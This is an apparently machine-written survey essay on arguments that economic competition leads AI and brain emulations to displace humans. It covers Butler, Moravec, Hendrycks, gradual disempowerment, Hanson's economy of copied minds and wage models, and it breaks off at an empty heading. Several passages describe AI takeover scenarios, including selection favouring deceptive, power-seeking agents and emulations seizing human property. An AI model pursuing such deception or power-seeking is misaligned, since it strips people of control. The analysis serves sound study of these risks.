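# Arguments that competition leads machine minds to displace biological ones

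## The argument and its terms

Since the nineteenth century, some writers have argued that competition will lead machine minds to displace biological ones. A machine mind here means either an artificial intelligence or an emulation, which is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The writers include roboticists, economists and philosophers, and they disagree about how much people stand to lose. They agree that when agents compete for income, security or room to reproduce, the winners are those that are fastest, most capable and easiest to copy.

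In general form the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Several agents compete for something scarce, such as customers, territory or electricity.
2. Machine minds can be faster than biological minds, cheaper to copy and more capable.
3. Those who use such minds, or who are such minds, gain on those who do not.
4. Nobody can stop the process.
5. So biological minds lose their place.

Hendrycks (2023) gives one of the fullest modern versions of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In this scenario, firms and armed forces give tasks to AI because it costs less and is more reliable than people. They check its output carefully at first, but stop after months or years without having to correct it. Eventually they give it open-ended goals, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that don't delegate in this way lose ground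 to those that do.

The third premise covers two different situations. When people own a firm that uses AI, some people gain relative to other people. Machine minds gain relative to humans only where they hold resources or make decisions in their own right.

### Origins

The English writer Samuel Butler published an early version of the argument less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He compared the watch, which had developed from the larger medieval clock, to animals whose ancestors had been larger. He argued that human use shaped machines as natural selection shaped plants and animals. People were therefore "creating our own successors", and man would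 become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

Butler expected people to survive this and probably to live better than before, since the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. He admitted that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and remarked that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. He developed the ideas further in his novel *Erewhon*, according to a later article in the same newspaper, preserved in Papers Past under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*.

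Butler wrote little about competition among the owners of machines, which the roboticist Hans Moravec took up in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). Moravec argued that even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages. They would cost far less to make and maintain, work without tiring, and live in places such as outer space, where keeping a human alive is very expensive. They could also engineer their own successors. He argued that societies, like organisms, face evolutionary pressure, and that those that expand fastest come to dominate. Communities with more machines per person would outgrow the rest until the ratio of people to machines approached zero, however benevolent the machines were. Moravec thought the necessary hardware might arrive within ten years, which was far too early, but his argument does not depend on the date.

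Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) brought the argument to a wide audience. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he predicted that machines would one day maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. This would complete a "genetic takeover", after which culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next and human DNA would find itself "out of a job". Machines would then no longer depend on humans, and Butler had based his hope of kind treatment on that dependence. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for The New Yorker, found the reasoning close to inexorable for a reader who grants that a machine can duplicate a mind, but faulted Moravec for hurrying past that question. The complaint matters a good deal for anyone hoping to live on as a program, but less for competition, because a machine that does the work takes the customers whether or not it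 has an inner life.

Moravec did not see the displacement of biological minds as a disaster. In a 1995 Wired interview, now in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said robots would not mean human extinction, just as a new generation of children does not mean the extinction of their parents.

### Work, control and existence

"Lose their place" can mean three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

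- **Loss of work.** A translator's clients switch to a program that does the same job for a few cents. She has lost her trade, but she still votes, and she may own a house and some shares.
- **Loss of control.** The directors of a company keep their seats and their dividends, but they approve whatever the software recommends, because a board that stops to check falls behind its competitors.
- **Loss of existence.** Machine-run industries outbid farms for land, water and power until people can no longer feed themselves, and the human population dwindles to nothing.

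An argument for one of these does not establish the next. Even the loss of work is conditional. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model human work as tasks of varying complexity. If there are always enough very complex tasks still to automate, people always have enough to do and wages may rise forever. But wages collapse if the tasks people can perform have a limit to their complexity and automation reaches it.

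Even if wages do collapse, people might still run the world and live well in it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that output can keep growing while wages fall, so everyone could in principle end up better off if a political settlement shares the gains. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, describes one such settlement. Robots do nearly all the work, and people live on pensions financed by taxes on robot companies, the retirement age having gradually fallen towards birth. Only humans vote, and they write the law into the software that governs each company's conduct, so they keep control, at least formally. But Moravec himself recognised that companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology and steer people much as adults redirect toddlers.

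Lost work therefore leads to lost control only with a further claim, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) provides one. It argues that states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has much less reason to give its citizens a say. This claim is about politics, so a model of wages cannot confirm it. People also need not lose their work before they lose control. Butler's humans have lost control but are busier than ever tending the machines.

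The step from losing control to ceasing to exist is larger still, since horses and dogs control very little and remain numerous. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the share of output paid as wages falls towards zero, but people keep a good income from capital or redistribution. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen if AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, or if the economy stopped maintaining the supply chains that people live on. Mass poverty is still some distance from extinction, which Kulveit and colleagues call plausible but not certain. For extinction, the machines' demand for resources would have to continue until no human anywhere could pay for food, and no human or machine with resources could care enough to keep some people alive. Moravec, in *Preview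 of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his later book *Robot*, also treats displacement from essential roles and displacement from existence as separate events. He thought "tame" machines could support people for a while between the two, though he expected the future to belong to "wild" ones.

### Selection pressure

When a drought uses up the small, soft seeds on an island, the Darwin's finches with beaks deep enough to crack large, hard ones survive more often. Their chicks inherit the deep beaks, so after a few seasons the average beak on the island is deeper. This happens without any finch intending it or attacking another.

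Selection pressure here means any difference in survival, copying or funding that makes some variants more common over time. The variants can be beaks, but also business methods, armies or computer programs. Whether these last three meet Lewontin's conditions, the requirements for natural selection proper, is disputed. In an invented example, two firms start at equal size. People run the first, which grows by 5 percent a year, and software runs the second, which grows by 10 percent. After fifty years the first firm is about 11 times its original size and the second about 117 times, so the firm run by software makes up 91 percent of their combined size.

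The human firm's share has fallen from half to 9 percent, although nobody has harmed it and it is richer than ever. Moravec's prediction about the ratio of people to machines also describes a relative decline. The ratio can approach zero while the number of people stays the same or rises. A falling share becomes an absolute loss only where both sides need something that does not grow with the economy, such as land.

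This is why the argument does not depend on a hostile machine, or even on a careless designer. In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company instructs its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and a few more things, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that selection would eventually favour deceptive and power-seeking agents. Competition may then produce hostility of a sort.

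In the competitive argument, people gradually give power to AI because refusing puts them at a disadvantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes AI's power to the fact that a force without it "would be outmatched". A better-known fear is that a single misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, will deceive them and then abruptly seize power.

Selection pressure is a tendency that other forces can hold back. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, observes that many countries have for decades restricted nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though this probably makes them somewhat less competitive. He argues that this freedom from competitive pressure may not last, because it depends on two present conditions. Incomes are far above subsistence, which may no longer be true once growth reaches physical limits, and technology changes too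 quickly for the practices best suited to one period to spread before the next begins. This argument concerns the long run, so it doesn't establish how strong the pressure is over the next few decades.

### What copying changes

A human expert takes years to train and can't be duplicated, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that an AI system can be replicated for the price of the computing power. If a firm started with one trained machine worker and doubled the number every month, it would have 4,096 after a year.

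| Time elapsed | Machine workers |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 4,096 |
| 24 months | about 16.8 million |
| 33 months | about 8.6 billion |

In under three years the copies outnumber the people now alive, and each starts with the full training of the original. A human couple who raise four children double their number in one generation, which takes about 25 years, and each child has to be educated.

Monthly doubling could not continue for long, because every copy needs hardware and energy. After twenty-five years, the number of copies would be 91 digits long. The machine population is limited by how fast factories can build computers and power stations. But even if the supply of computers doubled only once every two years, one machine worker would become about 5,800 in a human generation, while one human would become two. The conclusion that machines can multiply much faster than people therefore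 holds even at a much lower growth rate than the one assumed.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) warns that uploads, its word for emulations, could quickly bring about a Malthusian situation if nothing limited their copying. Their population would then grow until income per head fell to the minimum needed to keep a worker going, which for a machine is the cost of hardware and electricity. A human who had to compete at that wage could not buy food with it.

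### Whether anyone could stop it

The other three premises describe only a pressure, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth. The usual case for it concerns rivals. Bostrom wrote that if one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others would keep growing until they could invade it or force it to reform. Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, meaning one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. He lists three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among states, or defensive technology good enough to let a community ignore its competitors.

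Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that recent accounts of gradual human decline, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these accounts slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people in real societies would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps long before the technology matured, and that the path could branch or reverse. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the fourth premise as obvious. It is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues, because they explain why people would not coordinate. They argue that companies that profit from automation would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion. Jedlička also argues only that resistance would change the course of events, not that it would succeed. Even a successful revolt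 in one country would not answer Bostrom's point about rivals.

### What kinds of evidence bear on each premise

Researchers can observe present-day firms, AI developers and armed forces to see whether they compete as the first premise assumes, and whether they are handing decisions to machines. Measurements of what AI systems can do, and at what cost, bear on the second premise. The evidence on the claim that users of machine minds gain on everyone else is more varied. It includes economic and evolutionary models, experiments in which programs compete and copy themselves, and historical cases in which one way of life pushed out another. History also bears on whether anyone can stop the process, because governments have sometimes held back a profitable or militarily useful technology. The theory of how rivals reach and keep agreements is relevant to the same question. Reasoning about other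 civilizations addresses the wider question of whether the premises hold wherever technology arises or only under conditions peculiar to Earth.

The conclusion needs separate support for each of its three meanings. Wages and employment figures can measure a loss of work fairly directly. A loss of control is harder to measure, since the people who have lost it may still hold their positions and formally approve decisions. There can be no direct evidence of a loss of existence before it happens, so the case for it has to rest on models and on analogies with other species.

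## Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, has worked out in more detail than anyone else how cheap copying of minds could put humans out of work. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) is a short article that sets out the argument, and *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) expands it into a book about a society of brain emulations, or "ems". In the scenario in both works, emulations arrive before human-level AI, and human workers lose their jobs because copies of other workers will do the same job for less.

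### Copying a brain without understanding it

After nine years of AI research, Hanson thought that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face. Computers might therefore match the brain's processing power long before anyone could program them with human intelligence. Emulation would avoid this difficulty. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works, if she understands the language it is written in. In a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses and cells.

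Making an emulation of a particular brain would take a detailed scan, models of how each type of cell responds to signals, and a powerful computer. The scan records how the brain's cells connect and what state each is in. The computer runs a model of every cell, connected as in the scan. If the models are good enough, the emulation will respond as the original brain would, even though nobody understands how that brain thinks.

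### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an emulation who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no particular wish for more people like herself, and she would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start with only her skills and memories. Hanson argues that she might still agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. That depends mainly on whether a lawyer's wages, which the copy could earn, would cover some minimum standard of living.

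A copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings if wages are well above the lawyer's minimum. Suppose, for illustration, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. Hardware, electricity and loan repayments cost an emulation $10,000 a year, and this lawyer would find life worthwhile with another $5,000 to spend. She will then agree to copies at any wage above $15,000. Each copy competes for the same clients and lowers the wage a little, but she keeps making copies until the wage falls to $15,000.

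Even if all the other lawyers refuse to copy themselves, one willing lawyer can supply as many as the market will take. If a colleague will also copy herself and work for $12,000, the wage falls to $12,000 and the first lawyer's copies lose their clients. Hanson adds in a note that there must be enough willing copiers that they can't conspire to keep wages high. A single copier could limit her copies to keep her wage up, as a monopolist limits output, but rivals would undercut her.

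At these wages clients buy far more legal work, so the number of contract lawyers rises even though many of the original lawyers lose their jobs. A large fraction of the new lawyers are copies of the same woman.

The same happens in other trades, even those in which no emulation has any training, because an emulation can borrow money to learn a well-paid trade and then make copies that already know it. Training becomes like software, which is expensive to write but cheap to copy. Hanson suggested in 1994 that copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all jobs if scanning were expensive or if the earliest emulations had built up a long lead in experience. In the book, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals. He estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages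 would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, a Malthusian condition in which the population grows by copying instead of births.

Hanson expected some jobs to last longer than others. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors would be safer than programmers. A million similar minds might also do badly at work that needs fresh ideas. These limits affect which jobs copies take first and how quickly. Humans could keep earning wages permanently only if there were plenty of work that no copy could do as well at a similar price.

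### Speed, interest and growth

A computer can run a brain model faster than the brain itself runs. Hanson's 1994 figures for such an emulation come from a design on paper. He assumed that a model at human speed needs 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory. He also assumed nanomechanical computers, which would calculate with molecule-sized moving parts. On these assumptions, an emulation could have a human-shaped body 7 mm tall, think and move about 260 times faster than a person, and use about 16 watts. Hanson shrinks the body in proportion to the mind's speed, and 1.8 metres divided by 260 is about 7 mm.

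The book assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed. An emulation running 1,000 times faster therefore costs about 1,000 times as much per hour and does about the same amount of work per dollar.

But speed does change interest rates. To an emulation running at 260 times human speed, a calendar year feels like 260 years. A bond paying 5 percent a year would therefore pay it only about 0.02 percent per year of experience, which gives it little reason to save. If fast emulations can also increase their wealth faster, Hanson expects market interest rates to rise with their speed. Slower people, including biological humans, would then have a strong reason to save.

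Slow workers would also become less useful. At first, most colleagues and machines would work at human pace, so running emulations much faster wouldn't be worth the cost. Once emulations were common, whole communities could standardise on faster speeds. A contract that took a human lawyer a month of continuous work would take an emulation at 1,000 times human speed about 43 minutes. With high interest rates, the client would lose money on the delay, so even a human who worked for nothing might not be worth waiting for.

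The book assumes that the economy's output doubles every month. Hanson bases this partly on an estimate that today's factories need one to three months to produce machinery equivalent to their own. The economy now grows much more slowly because factories cannot make workers, but they could make the hardware that runs emulations. He has also modelled this effect in equations. He also notes that growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month, though he calls this only a weak clue.

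### Which minds multiply

Hanson accepts that few people capable of productive work today would be willing to live at subsistence, and that emulations with typical present-day values would stop copying themselves well before wages fell that far. But he doesn't expect those values to stay typical, because copying would put values under selection pressure.

A minority of biological humans that kept having many more children than everyone else would eventually outnumber them. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century. But outnumbering everyone else this way takes many generations, during which the world changes and some children adopt other values. An emulation's copy begins with exactly the values of the original and can start work immediately.

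Suppose that 999 emulations in a population of 1,000 refuse to make copies that would work for low wages, while one agrees, as do all its copies. After the willing emulation and its copies have doubled in number twenty times, about a million emulations accept low wages, and the 999 others make up about a tenth of one percent of the population. Most emulations now think a hard life is worth living, not because any of them changed its mind, but because the ones who thought otherwise made no copies.

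Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since copies of such people would be the most likely to repay their loans. Experimenters could also try the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, on copies that started out identical and keep whatever worked. Hanson doesn't advocate this and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thinks someone would do it if it were effective.

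Selection would also favour minds that accept short lives. Some ventures would probably fail but pay very well if they succeeded, and a copy that failed would lose its hardware and end. An emulation that saw this as little worse than forgetting a drunken party could take opportunities that others refused. In the book, "spurs" perform most of the labour. An emulation makes these copies at the start of a working day, and they end or retire when the day is over. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, gives the example of a surgeon whose employer saves a copy of her after one good night's sleep, runs it until it tires, deletes it and starts again from the saved version. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

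Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a line of copies the highest long-term return, including the return on leisure, so the most miserable emulations would not necessarily win. Emulations that copied themselves just for company would be numerous for a while, then lose out for lack of money. Luxuries that didn't pay for themselves would disappear. The book's emulations work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience, in comfortable virtual surroundings.

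The lawyer's wage would fall even if values didn't evolve, because a few people who would already accept low pay are enough to lower it. The evolution of values explains why wages would keep falling beyond that point, and why most of the population would come to approve of how it lived.

### What becomes of biological humans

In the book, humans lose all their work because they can no longer earn wages. But they start out owning everything the new economy grows from, including its land, shares and patents. If $10,000 of shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, they would be worth about $41 million after a year. Hanson expects humans' share of total wealth to fall while the amount they own rises quickly, and he compares them to comfortable retirees.

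This describes humans as a group, but someone whose only asset was her ability to work would gain nothing from the boom. Hanson therefore advises people to diversify their assets in advance, and he also discusses taxes to compensate the losers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes the book's scenario as one in which some humans live on their investments and all the others die out. On that reading, people without property or support would die because they had lost their work.

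The comfortable period might also be short. Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time, though fast emulations would experience it as thousands of years. He says little about what would come next.

Hanson argues that emulations might not take what humans own if they shared courts and banks with humans and kept human friends. In 1994 he made the case by considering why short people don't rise up and kill all the tall people. They might manage it if they could coordinate, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. The book makes the same point about retirees. Workers rarely rob them, partly because doing so would threaten the laws and financial institutions that protect everyone, and partly because workers have ties to them. Hanson therefore recommends integrating emulations into society and warns against treating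 them as property.

Hanson observed in 1994 that violence is more common between groups that live apart, yet in his book *The Age of Em*, humans live far from the emulations' cities. Friendships between humans and emulations would also be hard to keep up, because a day for a human is nearly three years for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

### Caplan's objections

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan reviewed the book harshly, although the two had already agreed on the central economic claim in an exchange on Econlib. They agreed that intelligent machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for human workers, so wages would fall to subsistence, but humans would live well because they would own land, capital and huge numbers of robots. Caplan objected to Hanson calling these humans marginal. He compared them to shareholders, who don't assemble cars but aren't thought to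 be dominated by the workers who do. In his view, people who own nearly everything are still in charge, even if they no longer work.

Hanson agreed that humans could own most of this world for a while. But when a reader of Caplan's review suggested that humans would control the emulations from the start, Hanson asked in reply how much control shareholders have over public companies today. Another reader, Peter McCluskey, made the difficulty more concrete in a comment on a later post by Caplan (2016). An owner who checked on the staff once a day would leave ordinary emulations unsupervised for years of their own time, and the fastest managers for something like millennia. A company that waited for its human owners to decide would probably lose to one that gave its managers more freedom. Competition would therefore penalise the owners who tried hardest to stay in control, which is a serious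 problem for Caplan's position.

Caplan replies that there is little reason to fear a revolt, because human owners would choose which brains to copy and would select for docility, as farmers do with livestock. He thinks they would pick humble workaholics with little personal life. Most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would probably allow owners to treat them as slaves. Owners could run test copies under threat of death to find out how much a worker can produce, and then punish any copy that produced less.

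Hanson disputes that emulations would be docile or enslaved. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human. He argues that the few hundred most productive people alive today are the best guide to emulations, and that these people aren't motivated by threats of pain. Caplan (2016) replied that they are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not and built a bomb quickly.

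In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the history of forced labour and concluded that it suits simple tasks better than complex ones. He added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first emulations would be successful volunteers who did not expect slavery. Some of his history is unreliable. He put slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted roughly a third in the slave states. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of his statements simply wrong.

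Hanson also concedes that copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill a whole sector if the law allowed slavery. The reasoning is the same as in the contract lawyer example, so a shortage of willing slaves wouldn't prevent the outcome Caplan describes. Hanson's better reply is that slavery would bring owners little profit, because a worker who earns barely more than the cost of its hardware has almost no surplus to take, and guards and punishments cost money.

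Much of the book depends on this dispute. When Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson recounted and got 63 percent, and found that half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be robot-like. But the claim that humans would lose their work doesn't depend on the dispute, since an emulation would take the lawyer's clients whether it was a docile slave or an ambitious free worker.

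Caplan thinks emulations would be dangerous if they are as human as Hanson supposes. They would live through millennia, or about 100 generations, in one human year, so even a 0.5 percent chance per generation of seizing human property would add up to around 40 percent over the year. The 0.5 percent is Caplan's illustration, and a tenth of that would give only about 5 percent a year, but he is right that any restraint would have to last through many generations of emulations to protect humans for even a short time. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope and no guarantee. After a public debate, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson had put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent.

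Caplan most harshly criticized the monthly doubling time, calling it the book's "single craziest claim" and saying he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present rate of growth. Zoning laws, shortages of raw materials and any task that emulations did badly could each slow the economy, and faster growth would run into more of these obstacles. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, answered that growth rates have twice jumped more than fiftyfold. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, so Caplan's argument is stronger here. But the lawyer would lose her clients even if the economy took ten years to double. Slower growth would mainly hurt the human investors, whose shares would no longer make them rich within months.

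### Alexander's objections

Alexander admired the book and accepted most of its reasoning, but he doubted that competition would stop at workers who still fall in love and take holidays. Hanson allows for small adjustments to emulated minds, such as a reduced sex drive. Alexander expects employers to go much further. They could give every worker the equivalent of a perfectly targeted stimulant, or control the part of its brain that produces pleasure, until it could think only about its task. He sees this leading to an economy in which algorithms run companies that sell only to other companies, with no human workers, investors or customers.

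In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that human habits exist because they once helped people compete, and that many still do. Breaks make workers more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and affection helps people work together. He noted that Alexander, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding job, was the kind of person an emulation economy would want to copy as he is. This argument is plausible for early emulations, whose makers could not safely change much. It is much less convincing later, when engineers know which habits help and can remove the rest. Hanson offered no long-term assurances.

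Alexander also thought that AI would come before emulation. Hanson had informally asked AI researchers how far their fields had advanced in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, which implied that human-level AI was centuries away. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers gave estimates of under fifty years, while Hanson had based his own guess of about a century for emulation on a few enthusiasts. He added that engineers usually succeed without copying biology, since aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and that researchers were still struggling to emulate a worm with very few neurons.

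### When AI is trained instead

Alexander was right that highly capable AI would come before brain emulation. Companies have built such AI by training networks on data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, argued that emulations would still matter, because they would run on the same fast hardware as other software and could win back many jobs from it. He had given his book, *The Age of Em*, a 5 percent chance of proving a useful guide, and he raised that to 80 percent. But he assumed that AI would improve as many specialised tools slowly accumulated, whereas a single trained model can now do paid work in many fields.

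The wage argument also applies to trained models, and is simpler in one respect. A trained model has skills that its makers didn't program and don't fully understand, much as an emulation would, and they can copy it just as easily. But nobody has to find a lawyer who thinks a copy's life worth living, so the minimum income she would accept no longer matters. The price of the model's work depends on the cost of hardware and energy, plus whatever its owner can charge. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human mental work. It argues that if the supply of AI workers grows much faster than the supply of railways and other physical capital, each additional worker adds less to output and human wages crash. Copies of a few models could still do most of the work, since developers pay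 for training once and then run many copies.

Hanson's account of how values evolve applies less directly to trained models. His emulations begin with human attitudes to poverty and death, and selection favours the hardiest. A trained model need not have such attitudes. Developers and their customers decide which models to copy, so selection can favour whatever sells. Most of the book's detail about clans, romance and religion has no clear application to them, because Hanson inferred it from human psychology.

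Ownership also differs. Hanson's emulations earn wages and accumulate property, which is why the human share of wealth declines. A company owns a trained model from the start, which is closer to Caplan's picture of humans owning all the machines, although the owners may be a small part of humanity. But the protection against robbery is weaker. Hanson thought emulations might spare humans partly because of friendships between the two, and emulations would also remember having been human, which a trained model never was. Shared laws and financial institutions could still protect human property, but only while the AI systems, or the people directing them, had something to lose by breaking them.

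## Economic models of wages and ownership

The effect of machines on wages is harder to predict across a whole economy than in a single trade like the contract lawyer's. Cheap machines compete with workers, but they also make the economy richer, and richer economies have usually paid people more. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models both effects in one set of equations. Its machine workers can be emulations or any other software able to do a person's job.

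### Hanson's growth model

A computer that tracks stock in a warehouse makes each human packer more valuable because she spends less time searching, while a robot that packs boxes takes her job. Economists say the computer complements her labour and the robot substitutes for it. Hanson assumes that all jobs in an economy complement one another, so machines that do a few jobs raise the wages of the people who do the rest. Once machines do most jobs, substitution usually outweighs this benefit.

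The simplest version of the model has this production function:

Y = A × L<sup>α</sup> × K<sup>β</sup> × M<sup>γ</sup>

Y is yearly output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, the sum of human workers, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U. M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. The exponents give the strength of each input's effect. If α is 0.25, 1 percent more labour produces about 0.25 percent more output.

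At first U is zero, because a machine worker costs more than it could earn. Investors start building them when the earnings cover both interest and the fall in the machine's value as newer ones get cheaper. Suppose a machine costing $100,000 has to earn $40,000 a year to satisfy its investors, and a person doing the same work also earns $40,000. Once machines and people earn the same, the price of machines sets the wage. If machine prices halve in two years, the same machine will cost $50,000 and need to earn only $20,000 a year, and a person can't charge more than that.

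Hanson then looks for steady growth, in which output rises by the same percentage every year. The formula is:

g<sub>Y</sub> = (g<sub>A</sub> + α × g<sub>H</sub> + γ × p) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Here g<sub>Y</sub>, g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>H</sub> are the growth rates of output, technology and the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.347. The numerator is 0.0207 and the denominator is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years.

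When machines can do all human work, human numbers stop mattering for growth, and computers take over labour's exponent. In the formula, α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. The fraction is now 0.1036 divided by 0.23, or 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. (Hanson's rates are instantaneous. With compounding, 45 percent comes to about 57 percent over a full year.)

In a third case, people want some services only from other people, perhaps because being served by a human carries status. If this leaves human labour with an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

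### Ten years of the model

A wage that halves every two years falls to 1/32 of its starting level in ten years. Over the same period, output growing at 45 percent a year, compounded continuously, multiplies about ninetyfold. Someone who earned $40,000 from work would then earn $1,250, while someone who received $10,000 from investments would receive about $900,000 if they kept the same share of the economy. In this model, workers lose their livelihood, but owners are displaced only if they lose their property.

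An owner has to reinvest some of the return to keep the same share. One who spends the whole return each year still has only the original capital after a decade, while everyone else's has grown ninetyfold.

The outcome for workers is very different if some jobs stay human. Wages then rise with output, because labour receives a constant fraction of it. On Hanson's numbers, that fraction first drops to a fifth of its old level, but wages then grow about nineteenfold in ten years and end up nearly four times as high as before. Workers' wages therefore depend heavily on how much rich owners will pay for human company and attention. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, lists this "relational sector" first among the things that might stay scarce.

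Hanson also works out a version in which machines take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. The takeover can still be quick. In one example, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years.

The assumptions that new machines appear instantly and never wear out inflate the predicted growth. To argue that such growth was plausible, Hanson also used a projection that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened. But he may have underestimated how fast prices would fall. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. With that value for p, output in Hanson's formula would double in less than three months, which is hard to believe when a power station takes years to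 build. The formula is more useful for showing which way wages and profits move than for predicting how fast.

### When automation lowers wages and when it raises them

In the model by Korinek and Suh, wages can collapse before machines can do everything. Wages are high as long as people are scarce in the tasks that only they can do. Further automation crowds people into fewer of these tasks, until some have to return to tasks that machines also do. At that point an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital.

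The threshold depends on how much capital there is. If the economy has nine units of capital for every unit of labour, wages collapse when machines can do 90 percent of tasks. With 99 units of capital, the threshold is 99 percent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one of their simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but investment catches up, labour becomes scarce again and wages recover. They also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for humans, such as priest and judge. The depth of the collapse follows partly from their assumption that a unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally productive at any task both can do.

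Even complete automation need not lower wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the main models using a standard production function:

Y = [(AK)<sup>ρ</sup> + (BL)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

In this formula, K is all capital, including robots, L is human labour, and A and B are their respective productivities. ρ, which can't exceed 1, measures how easily capital replaces labour. When ρ is above zero, capital can produce output without people. The table gives the wage of a single worker with a productivity of 1 as the effective quantity of machines, AK, grows a hundredfold. In the last row, machines and people also need land, which is fixed, and output is the square root of AK + BL.

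| | Wage with 100 units of machines | Wage with 10,000 units | Labour share with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people imperfectly (ρ = ½) | 11 | 101 | 1% |
| Machines replace people perfectly (ρ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Machines replace people perfectly and land is fixed | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005% |

The labour share, the fraction of output paid as wages, nearly vanishes in all three cases. But the wage itself rises ninefold in the first, stays the same in the second and falls tenfold in the third. A shrinking labour share is therefore weak evidence that workers are getting poorer.

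Only a small part of total income now goes to owners of land and other natural resources, so the last row probably describes a more crowded future economy better than the next few years. But wages can fall without a shortage of land. Investors might move their money out of tools that people use and into machines that work alone, leaving each worker with less equipment. In Hanson's model, wages fall because machine workers keep getting cheaper relative to everything else.

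Forecasts for the near future are much milder than either extreme. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 percent higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would have.

### Comparative advantage

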